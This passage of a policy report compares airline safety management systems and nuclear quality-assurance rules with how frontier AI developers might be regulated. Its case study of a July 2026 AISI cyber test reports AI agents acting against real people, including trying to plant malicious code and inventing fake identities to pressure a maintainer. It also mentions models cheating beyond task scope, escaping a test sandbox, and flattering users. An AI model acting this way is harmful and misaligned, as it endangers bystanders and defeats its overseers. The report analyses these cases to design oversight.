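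The idea predated the crash. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, had set an SMS standard for airlines in 2006, and the NTSB had been recommending the systems to aviation organizations since 2007. Congress wanted a final rule by July 2012, but the FAA didn't publish it until January 2015 and gave airlines three years to comply.

To justify the rule, the FAA identified 123 airline accidents between fiscal years 2001 and 2010 whose causes an SMS could have mitigated. It had first counted 172 but cut the number after public comments. The agency estimated benefits of $205 million to $472 million over ten years, against costs of $224 million. At the low end, the costs exceed the benefits, and the cost figure excludes what airlines would spend fixing the hazards they found. At the FAA's value of $8.9 million per life, the rule would have to save about 25 lives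 in ten years to cover its stated costs, half the number who died in the Colgan crash.

By 2018, the FAA had accepted an SMS from every Part 121 airline. The FAA's 2024 rule, *Safety Management Systems*, extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and many aircraft manufacturers, most of which have until May 2027 to comply. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The rule also added a duty to notify other organizations of hazards and requires manufacturers to send the FAA a summary of their confidential reports every six months.

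The FAA again based its case for the extension on a review of past accidents. Charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents and 121 deaths from 2015 to 2019. The FAA found that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of those accidents, all of which involved deaths or serious injuries. It estimated that the extension would cost $47.4 million a year and did not quantify the benefits.

### Whether an SMS reduces accidents

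Hindsight weakens both reviews. An analyst who already knows how a crash happened can usually imagine an SMS catching the cause, but the airline would have had to identify that hazard among hundreds of others before anybody was hurt, and then spend money to address it.

Accident statistics don't settle whether an SMS improves safety, either. No passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline between the Colgan crash and April 2018, and most of that period came before the deadline for having an SMS. But 72 of roughly 90 airlines had joined the FAA's voluntary SMS program by January 2012, so some of the benefit might have come before the deadline. The rule then applied to every airline on the same schedule, so researchers had no group without an SMS for comparison. In 2024 the FAA still described its evidence from volunteers as "anecdotal". One participant reported that its executives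 now acted on high-risk problems within hours, and another reported a substantial drop in the main risks it tracked.

Research on whether safety management systems work is limited. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), conducted for Australia's transport accident investigator, found 2,009 articles, of which 37 directly addressed the question. Those studies were too few and too weak to show whether the systems work in high-reliability transport. *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson and colleagues, 2007), a review of workplace safety systems, found mostly favorable results, but the studies were too weak to support a recommendation for or against the systems.

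The main objection to an SMS is that it can produce documents without making anyone safer. The FAA estimated that planning and documenting the systems would take 90 airlines about 300,000 hours of work a year for three years, or one to two full-time employees at each. Members of the National Academies committee knew of organizations that had followed the FAA's SMS criteria strictly, with no visible sign that the system led to any change. The committee suggested tracking how many reports employees file and how many changes follow. A very low number of reports suggests that employees don't trust the system, and a very low number of changes suggests that managers aren't listening. These measures would help an inspector spot an SMS that exists only on paper, but they wouldn't show that a working one prevents accidents.

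Better evidence comes from outside aviation, where scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare it with rules that require a particular technology and rules that require a measurable result. They argue that requiring companies to plan makes most sense when companies are too different for one technology to suit them all and the government can't easily measure the result. Companies also know more about their own operations than regulators do. The weakness is that a company benefits less from safety than the public does, so it may plan well but carry out little of the plan.

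Bennear (2007) tested the approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* by comparing factories in states with and without laws that made them write plans for reducing pollution. Toxic releases fell further where planning was compulsory, but the extra reduction faded after about six years, possibly because factories made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) found that workers and site managers at Australian mines who mistrusted head office followed its safety system only superficially.

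Frontier AI closely fits Coglianese and Lazer's conditions because developers differ, nobody can measure a model's safety directly, and the companies know far more than any regulator. On this evidence, an SMS would be worth requiring, with modest expectations and with inspectors who check for changes in behavior as well as reviewing documents.

### The July 2026 test, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. In late July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models, to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious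 code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common practice. A fair test of Part 5's procedure is what it would have produced on July 24, the day before the trouble began.

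AISI already had some warnings. On July 21 it had published an analysis of cheating, meaning actions outside the scope of a task, and reported that every model it had tested for this had tried to cheat. In one earlier test, CyberScoop reported, a model given an accidentally unsolvable task was so persistent that it wrote and ran code to cheat. Also on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

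Under section 5.51, a new simulated network or a more capable model would trigger risk management, as a new fleet does at an airline. This step might have made the biggest difference. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities improved. Because the test was routine, nothing prompted AISI to reconsider.

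The system analysis under section 5.53 would have listed the open internet as an interface, along with every site an agent could reach. It would also have shown, under personnel and equipment, that nobody was watching the runs live and, under procedures, that the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone.

An analyst could have foreseen from there that an agent might cheat by acting on an outside system, and that a misconfigured task might push it to do so. The fake identities were harder to foresee, as were one agent's public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. AISI says the extent and severity of the behavior surprised it. But an analyst didn't need to predict the particular tricks, because restricting the network would have blocked nearly all of them.

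For section 5.55, an analyst would have rated the severity as high, since malicious code in a popular project can spread to many computers. The likelihood would have been much harder to rate. The Decoder reported that AISI's cheating rates for five models ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. That suggests roughly 10 to 17 cases of cheating in 122 runs, but the figures don't show how often a cheating agent reaches an outside system. If one case in a hundred did, the chance of at least one outside action during the test was roughly 9 to 16 percent. If one in ten did, it was about 60 to 80 percent. Even the lower range is far too high for a severe harm, so the analyst would not have needed to know which assumption was right.

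The natural control was a list of permitted sites, as AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It could also have monitored the runs live and confirmed that each task was solvable, and it has since promised to do both. AISI could easily have told the models to leave real people alone, but it couldn't have relied only on that instruction because it already knew that models went outside the scope of their tasks.

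Section 5.57 is hard to apply here because Anthropic did not configure the test, and AISI, which ran it, would not hold an AI developer's certificate. An airline remains responsible under Part 5 for work it contracts out, but AISI is a government evaluator, and Anthropic can't supervise it as an airline supervises a contractor. Each party would have needed its own analysis, with AISI covering the test setup and Anthropic covering the decision to supply a model with its safeguards off.

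The notification duty might have helped in the other direction. Forkast reported that Anthropic paused its own cyber evaluations on July 23, two days before the AISI agents began acting on the internet. If Anthropic already suspected that its models would attack real systems when a test environment was open to the internet, a rule like section 5.57 would have required it to warn outside testers at once. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the incident, Anthropic describes asking everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices that includes blocking the internet by default and monitoring in real time.

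Section 5.57 would not have protected the maintainer, though, because it covers people who contribute to the safety of the company's own services, and the maintainer was a bystander. An AI version should also require labs to warn outsiders exposed to a hazard.

### Rating likelihood without operating data

Larkfield could calculate its risk because it had years of landings in the same type of airplane. AI developers also have plenty of records, but those records describe models that a developer may replace within months. When Anthropic reviewed its testing incidents, for example, it used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no case as severe as the four it already knew about.

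The July test shows how poorly earlier cheating rates can predict later behavior. Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate that The Decoder reported, at 7.8 percent. Its successor, Mythos 5, acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, more than twice that rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in 12.6 percent of earlier runs but acted against outsiders in one of 35. Different test conditions account for some of the gap, but analysts have to rate new models in new conditions.

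Several papers from 2025 apply established hazard analysis to frontier AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, by Mylius, uses a method that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson helped develop. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, then asks how each control action could cause harm by not happening when needed, happening when it shouldn't, coming at the wrong time, or lasting too long or not long enough. Mylius applied the method to a published safety argument for keeping an AI agent under control and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis could miss.

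One control action in the July test was ending a run. Asking what would happen if nobody ended the run raises the question of who would know that it needed ending. In July, that was a security team, which noticed unusual traffic on the fourth day. The method is therefore useful for section 5.53, but it does not produce probabilities.

For those, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues, borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the paths from a model's abilities to possible harms, then rate each path's severity and likelihood in bands and record their reasons. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues break cyberattacks into steps and use expert judgment to estimate how much AI helps with each one. Their estimates can start from the record of cyberattacks that happened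 before AI could help. There is no comparable history of AI agents inventing people to get their code accepted, so an estimate of that risk is a judgment, and putting it in a band on a matrix can make it look more certain than it is.

A regulator could deal with the gap by requiring a developer with no relevant data to place the hazard in the highest likelihood band until tests of that model, under those conditions, justified a lower one. The July test would have failed under this rule without any argument about percentages. Developers would object that the rule also blocks harmless work. It would, unless they first limited the possible severity by restricting what the model can reach, which is a reasonable requirement.

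### Which components would suit an AI developer

The safety policy requirements carry over to AI labs. Large developers already publish safety frameworks under state law, and Part 5 would add some useful details, such as which managers may accept a risk. An inspector could take ten accepted risks from the records and check that an authorized person signed each one beforehand.

Some parts of safety risk management would carry over to AI companies only under certain conditions. A company could start right away on the triggers, the system analysis and the warnings to others. Rating risk would need a shared scale with a default for unmeasured hazards, and pooled incident rates from all developers. It would also need minimum safety rules written by someone outside the company, as a letter of compliance does.

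Safety assurance carries over to AI developers, and it is probably the component they need most. Anthropic monitored its internal agents before the July incidents but, by its own account, generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. In some cases its staff had also dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. An audit could catch both problems. Confidential reporting would be just as easy to set up, but it depends on people seeing what goes wrong. The National Academies warned that automation may make safety problems harder for aviation workers to notice, and a developer's staff see only a small part of what thousands of agents do. Automated searches of the agents' logs would have to find the problems staff miss, and people would have to check a sample of what the searches pass as harmless.

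Safety promotion also applies to AI labs, although training records would be weak evidence of it. An inspector would learn more by asking a night-shift engineer how to stop an agent and whom to call.

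## The quality assurance program a nuclear plant must run

A nuclear plant's quality assurance (QA) program, unlike an airline's SMS, checks work against existing specifications. Its legal basis is Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's rules, a list of 18 criteria that dates from 1970.

### A hearing that stopped in 1968

In *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, a report that the NRC sent to Congress in 1984, Altman, Ankrum and Brach trace the criteria to a dispute over the Zion plant in Illinois. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which the NRC replaced in 1975, proposed that every plant should have a QA program but did not say what the program should contain. In 1968 the board considering Zion's operating license halted the hearings and refused to continue them until the owner presented a program for assuring quality and the AEC developed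 criteria for judging one.

Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) staff had a draft by March 1969. They drew on the Defense Department's and NASA's quality requirements and on experience with the AEC's own reactors, according to the agency's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50* (1969). The final version appeared in June 1970.

California, New York and Illinois now require safety frameworks but have no criteria for judging them, which is roughly the position the AEC was in before the Zion hearings.

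### What the program covers, and how it enters the license

*Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations defines quality assurance as the "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence that an item will work in service. The program covers structures, systems and components, such as emergency cooling pumps, that prevent accidents dangerous to the public or limit their consequences. It also covers all work that affects their safety functions, from design and purchasing to repairs and refueling. The controls on each item should match its importance to safety.

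A company describes its program in the safety analysis report, the document in its license application meant to show that the plant is safe. The preliminary report, for a construction permit, covers design, construction and testing. The final report, for an operating license, covers the controls for running the plant and must explain how they will satisfy Appendix B, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. The NRC reviews the description before issuing each permit or license.

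The license then obliges the company to follow the program. The company may change the program without asking the NRC, unless the change reduces a commitment that the agency has accepted. A reduction needs prior approval, though it counts as approved if the NRC does not respond within 60 days. An AI developer can weaken its safety framework without anyone's permission. The nuclear rule could be applied to AI immediately, because an agency does not need an agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is to see that a company is promising less.

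### The 18 criteria

The criteria fall into seven groups:

- **Organization and program (I, II):** who does what, the independence of the quality staff, and a written program with trained people to run it
- **Design and purchasing (III, IV, VII):** control of designs, purchase documents and suppliers
- **Instructions and documents (V, VI):** written procedures for work that affects quality, and control over changes to them
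- **Materials and processes (VIII, IX, XIII):** identification of parts, control of special processes such as welding, and proper handling and storage
- **Inspection and testing (X, XI, XII, XIV):** independent inspection, planned tests, accurate instruments, and tags or labels that show an item's status
- **Problems (XV, XVI):** control of items that don't meet requirements, and correction of what went wrong
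- **Evidence (XVII, XVIII):** records and audits

Most of the criteria are general. Criterion XVIII calls for "appropriately trained personnel" to carry out audits but does not define the training. The industry fills in such details through NQA-1, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers first published in 1979 with the same 18-part structure. NQA-1 requires a lead auditor to have taken part in at least five QA audits within the previous three years, which an inspector can check. NQA-1 isn't a regulation, but the NRC accepts particular editions as a way to comply, through guides such as its *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Design and Construction)* (1985).

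### One weld, from specification to record

Suppose a fictional plant, Tarnbrook, replaces a valve in a pipe that would carry cooling water to the reactor in an emergency. A welder has to join the new valve to the pipe.

Tarnbrook's engineers first write an instruction for the job. It specifies the filler metal, the maximum temperature of the pipe between passes of the torch, and the inspection results that make the weld acceptable. Criterion V requires such acceptance criteria, in numbers or in words. Under Criterion VI, an authorized person approves the instruction, and the current version has to reach the place where the work happens, because a welder using an outdated drawing could make a sound weld in the wrong place.

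Each piece of metal carries a heat number, which identifies the batch of molten metal it came from and links the piece to a certified material test report. *Preliminary Cost Information for Nuclear Components* (Cadwallader, 2011) describes the report as documentation that follows the material from the foundry to the finished component, with a chemical analysis and tests of physical properties. If the foundry later discovers a bad batch, Tarnbrook can find every part made from it.

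Appendix B treats welding as a special process because looking at a finished weld can't reveal everything about it, so Criterion IX covers both the procedure and the welder. Tarnbrook uses a procedure that has produced sound welds on test pieces, which technicians cut up and examined, and its welder has passed a test in that procedure. Before welding starts, an inspector other than the welder checks that the valve and pipe line up. The instruction marks this check as a hold point, so the job can't continue until the inspector agrees.

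After the weld cools, a technician takes a radiograph, an X-ray-like image of the metal, which shows a small area where the valve and the pipe did not fuse. Criterion XV now applies. The inspector writes a nonconformance report and tags the weld so that nobody puts the pipe into service by mistake. The plant can accept the item as it is, reject it, repair it or rework it, but it must follow a written procedure in each case. The welder grinds out the flaw and welds the joint again, and a second radiograph shows no flaw.

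The pressure test comes next. Criterion XI requires a written test procedure with limits taken from the design. The procedure must also ensure that prerequisites are met, instruments are adequate and conditions are suitable. Tarnbrook has to hold the pipe at 1,500 pounds per square inch for ten minutes. Criterion XII requires regular calibration of the gauge. Suppose a check the following spring finds that the gauge reads 4 percent high. The true test pressure was then only about 1,440, which is too low. NQA-1 requires the plant to reconsider earlier results from that gauge, including this weld's test.

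Reworking the joint fixed one weld, but when a problem is significant, Criterion XVI also requires the plant to find the cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report the cause and the action to management. Tarnbrook's records show similar flaws in two other welds that month, and the same welding machine made all three. A technician finds that the machine delivers less current than its display shows. Tarnbrook repairs it, adds a monthly check and re-examines the 11 other welds made with it. Without a record of which machine made which weld, Tarnbrook would have had to re-examine every weld from that period.

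Under Criterion XVII, the inspection record must identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable and what the plant did about any deficiency. Staff must also be able to retrieve the record. A year later, under Criterion XVIII, an auditor with no responsibility for welding might pick this joint, ask for its file, and check that the welder's qualification was current on the day of the weld and that someone re-examined all 11 welds.

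A sound weld can therefore fail, just as a defective one does, if the plant has no proof that it is sound. A lack of such proof helped end a nuclear project that was almost complete.

### Marble Hill, Midland and Zimmer

By the early 1980s, five American nuclear projects had become notorious for quality problems: Marble Hill in Indiana, Midland in Michigan, Zimmer in Ohio, South Texas, and Diablo Canyon in California. Congress ordered a study, which Altman and colleagues carried out for the NRC.

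Their team visited six plants between November 1982 and August 1983. Marble Hill, South Texas and Diablo Canyon had major problems, while Vogtle in Georgia, St. Lucie 2 in Florida and Palo Verde in Arizona apparently did not. The team also studied Zimmer, using a consultant's analysis, and Midland, using official records and interviews with NRC staff. The visits were meant to find out why some projects had gone wrong, not to inspect the plants, so the team looked at management's attitudes, staffing, and how information moved through the company.

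Altman and colleagues concluded that the root cause was management. Bad workmanship contributed, but they judged that it mostly resulted from poor planning and supervision. All the companies had to describe a program that met the 18 criteria, but some didn't carry theirs out. At one company, executives had been warned that the QA manager might try to build an "empire", so they kept refusing the manager's requests for more inspectors, who turned out to be needed. In some companies, three or four layers of management separated the quality manager at the site from the executive in charge, and bad news was softened as it passed up through them.

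Inexperience made this worse. Marble Hill, South Texas and Zimmer were their owners' first nuclear projects, and one chief executive had called his company's planned plant "just another tea kettle". Palo Verde's owner was also new to nuclear power, but it hired experienced people, created a separate nuclear division and gave the main construction roles to one experienced contractor, and construction went well. The company ran into trouble after it put an executive who knew only fossil-fuel plants in charge of preparing the plant to operate. Experience wasn't enough at Midland, where both the owner and the main contractor had worked on nuclear plants before.

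The NRC shared the blame. It had issued construction permits without seriously examining whether applicants could manage a nuclear project, and its inspectors had concentrated on paperwork and given too little attention to the finished work.

Marble Hill's owner abandoned it in 1984 after spending about $2.5 billion. Midland's owner stopped work the same year, and the site later became a gas-fired power station. The NRC had halted safety-related construction at Zimmer because the system for showing that the plant met the rules had broken down. Altman and colleagues thought the high cost of proving compliance had apparently ended the nuclear project. The owners converted the plant to burn coal, and it opened in 1991. South Texas and Diablo Canyon went into service and still run. Rising costs and weak demand for electricity also hurt nuclear projects in those years, so quality failures don't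 explain every cancellation.

The team visited only three of about sixty projects without known major problems. It also knew beforehand which plants had failed, which made it easy to find management faults in those projects. The team did not try to measure whether QA made plants safer, and it left out plants already in operation. But the main finding is hard to dismiss, because some of these projects failed badly even though the same 18 criteria applied to all of them. Appendix B doesn't make a company capable, though it gives a capable one a way to find its mistakes.

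An agency licensing AI developers should therefore judge the applicant as well as its documents. Wexcombe, the fictional AI developer, would be like a first-time owner. The agency could ask which of Wexcombe's senior people had run training and safety testing on that scale, and whether they had the authority to stop a run. Altman and colleagues recommended that utilities demonstrate their management ability before getting a permit and again about every two years during construction. Because AI development moves faster, an agency would need to check more often.

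### What nuclear-grade quality costs

Cadwallader collected estimates from cost specialists at Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear-grade valves and similar mechanical parts cost two to three times as much as commercial ones, and nuclear steels cost up to ten times as much as ordinary industrial steels. Some of the difference pays for better alloys, and the rest for tests, inspections and documents. Nuclear-grade electrical equipment costs less than twice as much as ordinary equipment.

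*A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017) estimated that strict quality standards accounted for 23 percent of the total cost of a plant's concrete and 41 percent of the cost of its steel, counting materials and labor. Nuclear concrete therefore cost about 30 percent more than the same concrete built to ordinary standards, and nuclear steel about 70 percent more. These percentages apply only to concrete and steel, not to the cost of the whole plant.

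The effect on construction time is less clear. Altman and colleagues cite a 1979 University of Texas study of ten power plant projects, which counted about 27 hours that construction workers lost each week. Of these, 2.7 went to waiting for inspections, 6.3 to waiting for materials, and 5.7 to redoing work, some of which good inspection can prevent. St. Lucie 2 took about six years to build, roughly half the industry average, under the same regulations as plants that took far longer. Its owner started with a nearly complete design because it had just built an almost identical unit.

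Nobody has shown how much the premium improves safety. Every American plant licensed since 1970 has had to follow Appendix B, so there is no comparison group. Dawson and Sabharwall call for a cost-benefit analysis and say the industry should reduce the premium if it can't justify it. The best argument for paying it is that emergency equipment is idle most of the time, so a faulty pump may go unnoticed for twenty years until an emergency, whereas a factory would soon notice a fault in a pump it was using.

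One objection to Appendix B is that many parts within its scope hardly affect the risk of an accident. The NRC partly accepted this in 2004, when it let plants remove safety-related parts of low importance from the program. Strict rules can also drive good suppliers away. Cadwallader reported that makers of electrical components were abandoning nuclear-grade products because the market was small and the paperwork expensive, so plants had begun to buy industrial parts instead. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, has used the shortage of suppliers with NQA-1 programs to argue for an alternative.

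### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise all its regulations. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose the changes and 18 months to finish them.

The first change to reach Appendix B was modest. On March 30, 2026, the NRC amended it to cover companies that apply under Part 53, a new, optional set of licensing rules meant to suit any reactor technology. These applicants still have to meet all 18 criteria.

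On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed a larger change, Appendix T, a voluntary alternative for applicants who meet certain conditions. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, Appendix T would explicitly direct companies to match the controls to each item's contribution to risk, and would use terms and methods common in other industries. It would also end NRC oversight of suppliers where appropriate. The NRC (2026) promotes it as an "internationally aligned" framework that would make the supply chain more flexible. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the commissioners should review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That schedule misses the order's November 2026 deadline.

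An AI agency could learn from this without waiting for the result. Appendix B already called for controls in proportion to an item's importance, but the NRC now thinks companies need much more explicit direction on how to scale them. An AI rule should say from the start which systems need the full set of controls.

### A training run under Appendix B

Suppose Wexcombe runs such a program while it trains its model, W-1. Criterion I concerns the company's structure, and Criteria III, IV and VII mostly concern its designs and suppliers. The other criteria apply directly to the training run.

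| Criteria | What Wexcombe would keep | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| II, program | A list of the safeguards and training steps that the program covers | Carries over |
| V and VI, instructions and documents | An approved training plan with code version, data and stopping rules, and every change during the run | Carries over |
| VIII and XIII, identification and storage | A digital fingerprint for each dataset and each saved copy of the weights, and secure storage for both | Carries over |
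| IX, special processes | The training method and the qualifications of the staff | Conditional: needs a way to qualify a method |
| X and XIV, inspection and status | Code checks by a second person, and a label on each saved copy showing the tests it has passed | Carries over |
| XI and XII, tests and instruments | Test procedures with limits set in advance, and accuracy checks on automated graders | Conditional: needs agreed limits and reference answers |
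| XV, nonconforming items | A report and a decision for each failed test, warning or bad batch of data | Carries over |
| XVI, corrective action | The cause of each serious problem and the action taken | Carries over for staff errors; conditional for model behavior |
| XVII and XVIII, records and audits | All of the above, in a form that an auditor can search | Carries over |

The program would work best on Wexcombe's safeguards. In a reactor, Appendix B covers the equipment that prevents or limits accidents. Wexcombe's equivalents are the access controls on the weights, the monitors on its agents, and the switch that shuts the agents down. These are mostly ordinary software, so engineers can specify what each one must do and test whether it does.

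The model is harder to cover because nobody can read its weights and learn how it will behave. Welding poses a similar problem. Where nobody can inspect a product, Criterion X of Appendix B calls for monitoring the methods, equipment and people that made it. For a model, that makes the training log important evidence. Such logs are practical to keep, and in 2022 Meta published the working logbook for its OPT-175B model, including hardware failures, restarts and changes of settings.

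But a good log doesn't supply everything a welding file does. Technicians qualify a welding procedure by cutting up sample welds, and no comparable test can show that a training method reliably produces a safe model. A complete file on W-1 would prove that Wexcombe followed its plan, but it would not give "adequate confidence" that W-1 will behave well in service, so that central aim of Appendix B does not carry over to the model itself.

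Test conditions matter as much when testing AI as when testing a pipe. Under Criterion XI, Wexcombe's staff would have to confirm before each hazardous test that every task was solvable and that the network was closed. AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity test would have failed the network check.

Automated graders, which are often AI models, need the same attention as Tarnbrook's gauge. Suppose Wexcombe will release W-1 only if it completes fewer than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the grader's marks put the rate at 17 percent. Staff then check those marks against the marks of human experts and find that the grader misses one success in four. If it never credits a failure as a success, the true rate is 17 divided by 0.75, or about 23 percent, and W-1 has failed the test. Wexcombe would also have to reconsider every earlier model that this grader had passed.

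A developer's public report on a model shows much less than this. California's law requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Many developers publish far more test scores than the law requires, but their reports seldom let a reader work out which saved copy of the model each test used, which runs the staff threw out and why, or when anyone last checked the grader. Wexcombe wouldn't need to publish these details, but it would need to keep them for inspectors, as a nuclear plant does.

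### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or planning something impulsive. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had combined several changes, including newer data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI afterward believed that together they had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The model did well on the standard tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released it.

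Criterion XI begins with identifying every test the product needs. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, its models were already supposed to avoid sycophancy. An auditor with no knowledge of machine learning would have found that a sycophancy test was missing by comparing those guidelines with the list of release tests.

Criterion XV would have required OpenAI to put the testers' doubts in a report and document its decision about them. This might not have changed the outcome, since OpenAI did consider the doubts before releasing the update. But the doubts would have been harder to dismiss, because the decision to accept the problem would have been on record. The same rule would have applied to the automated warnings that Anthropic's staff dismissed.

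Within about a week, OpenAI did much of what Criterion XVI requires. It withdrew the update, published a likely cause and promised changes, including treating behavior problems as a reason to block a release. But OpenAI was not required to let outsiders check whether it had made those changes and whether they worked. A nuclear plant must audit its own corrective actions, and NRC inspectors can check them too.

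OpenAI also identified only a likely cause. Tarnbrook's technician could measure the current from a faulty welding machine, but to confirm its cause OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with different changes left out. Three changes make eight possible combinations, and each would need its own training and testing. A company can afford that for a late adjustment to a model, but not for a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. An AI version of Criterion XVI should require the developer to run the experiment where it is affordable, and otherwise to add a safeguard that works whatever the cause was, such as removing the model's access to the systems it misused.

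## The standard a quality program checks against

Every record of Tarnbrook's weld can be complete and correct even if the plant is unsafe. Suppose the pump on that pipe gets its emergency power from diesel generators 10 feet above the river, because the plant's designers assumed that no flood would exceed 9 feet. If the river can rise 12 feet, an auditor who checks the weld, the pump and the generators against their specifications will find nothing wrong.

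Something similar happened at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011. An earthquake cut off outside power, and the emergency generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded most of them. The plant's defenses were designed for a wave of about 6 meters, although a 2008 calculation inside TEPCO, the operator, had put the possible wave above 15 meters. TEPCO had a poor QA record (in 2002 it admitted falsifying inspection reports), but better records would not have prevented the flooding, while designing for a higher wave might have.

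A QA program mostly checks whether work conforms to its specification. Safety management is supposed to keep checking whether the specification is adequate, that is, whether meeting it makes the plant safe enough. Larkfield Air's flights carried all the fuel its plan required, but the airline learned from its flight data that the plan was wrong.

The division isn't absolute, because Criterion III of Appendix B requires a plant to check that its designs are adequate. The NRC's July 2026 proposal distinguishes verifying a design (showing that it conforms to its specifications) from validating it (showing that the finished item performs its safety function). But neither check tests whether the assumed conditions are right. Tarnbrook's engineers would confirm only that the generators keep running in the assumed 9-foot flood.

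Wexcombe has the same problem with its rule that W-1 must complete fewer than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the right tasks on the right saved copy and checked the grader. But nothing in the file shows that 20 percent is a safe limit, or that the tasks resemble what a real attacker would do.

### The licensing basis

Inspectors hold a nuclear plant to its licensing basis. Part 54 of the NRC's rules defines this as the NRC requirements that apply to the plant, the plant's design basis, and the company's written commitments on how it will meet the requirements. The company therefore wrote much of the licensing basis itself, and what it wrote became binding once it was submitted and the NRC relied on it.

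The NRC can change the licensing basis through new rules and orders, although it must usually justify new requirements for existing plants. The company can also change parts of the licensing basis, and the test a change must meet depends on which part it affects.

| Part of the licensing basis | The plant may change it alone if | Otherwise it needs | Wexcombe's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications (operating limits in the license) | Never | A license amendment | Limits on training runs and on what agents may reach |
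| Equipment and procedures in the safety analysis | The change passes the tests in section 50.59 | A license amendment | Agent monitors, shutdown switch, release tests |
| QA program | It reduces no commitment | NRC approval, or 60 days without an answer | Rules for records, checks and audits |
| Security plan | Security stays as effective | A license amendment | Protection of the weights |

The rules also treat questions about conformity and adequacy differently. Under section 50.54(f), the NRC (2016) can demand a sworn statement to check whether a plant complies with its licensing basis, without first justifying the request. For any other information, it must show that the possible safety significance justifies the burden of responding.

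### Reducing a commitment

Section 50.54(a), which governs changes to the QA program, lists six kinds of change that don't count as reductions. Most are administrative, such as replacing specific job titles with generic ones or deleting text that repeats a standard the plant already follows. A plant may also adopt a newer QA standard that the NRC has approved, or reorganize its QA staff if they stay sufficiently independent of cost and schedule pressure. For a reduction, the company must send a letter that identifies the change, gives the reason and explains why the program still satisfies Appendix B.

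The nuclear industry, through NEI, petitioned to replace this test with one that would require approval only if a change affected a plant's technical specifications or raised a safety question the NRC had not reviewed (NRC, 1999). The NRC kept the commitment test and added the six exceptions. Part 53, the new licensing route, uses the same test.

An AI agency could use the NRC's version right away because it starts with comparing two documents, whereas NEI's version requires a judgment about safety.

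### Changing the plant

Section 50.59 covers changes to equipment and procedures, along with tests and experiments that the safety analysis doesn't describe. A change needs a license amendment if it meets any of eight conditions. Four ask whether it would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident or of an equipment malfunction. The other four ask whether it would:

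- make possible a type of accident that the safety analysis has not considered
- make possible a malfunction with a result that the analysis has not considered
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation that the analysis relies on

When the NRC wrote the current version in 1999, it did not let plants use probabilistic risk assessment to decide what counts as minimal. It now proposes to allow this because the industry has since had decades of practice. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, gives the proposed limits. A change may add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and the plant's total must stay below 10⁻⁴. The limits for a large early release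 of radiation are ten times stricter. The rule needs both limits because each change can use up to half a percent of the total for core damage, so 200 such changes could use all of it.

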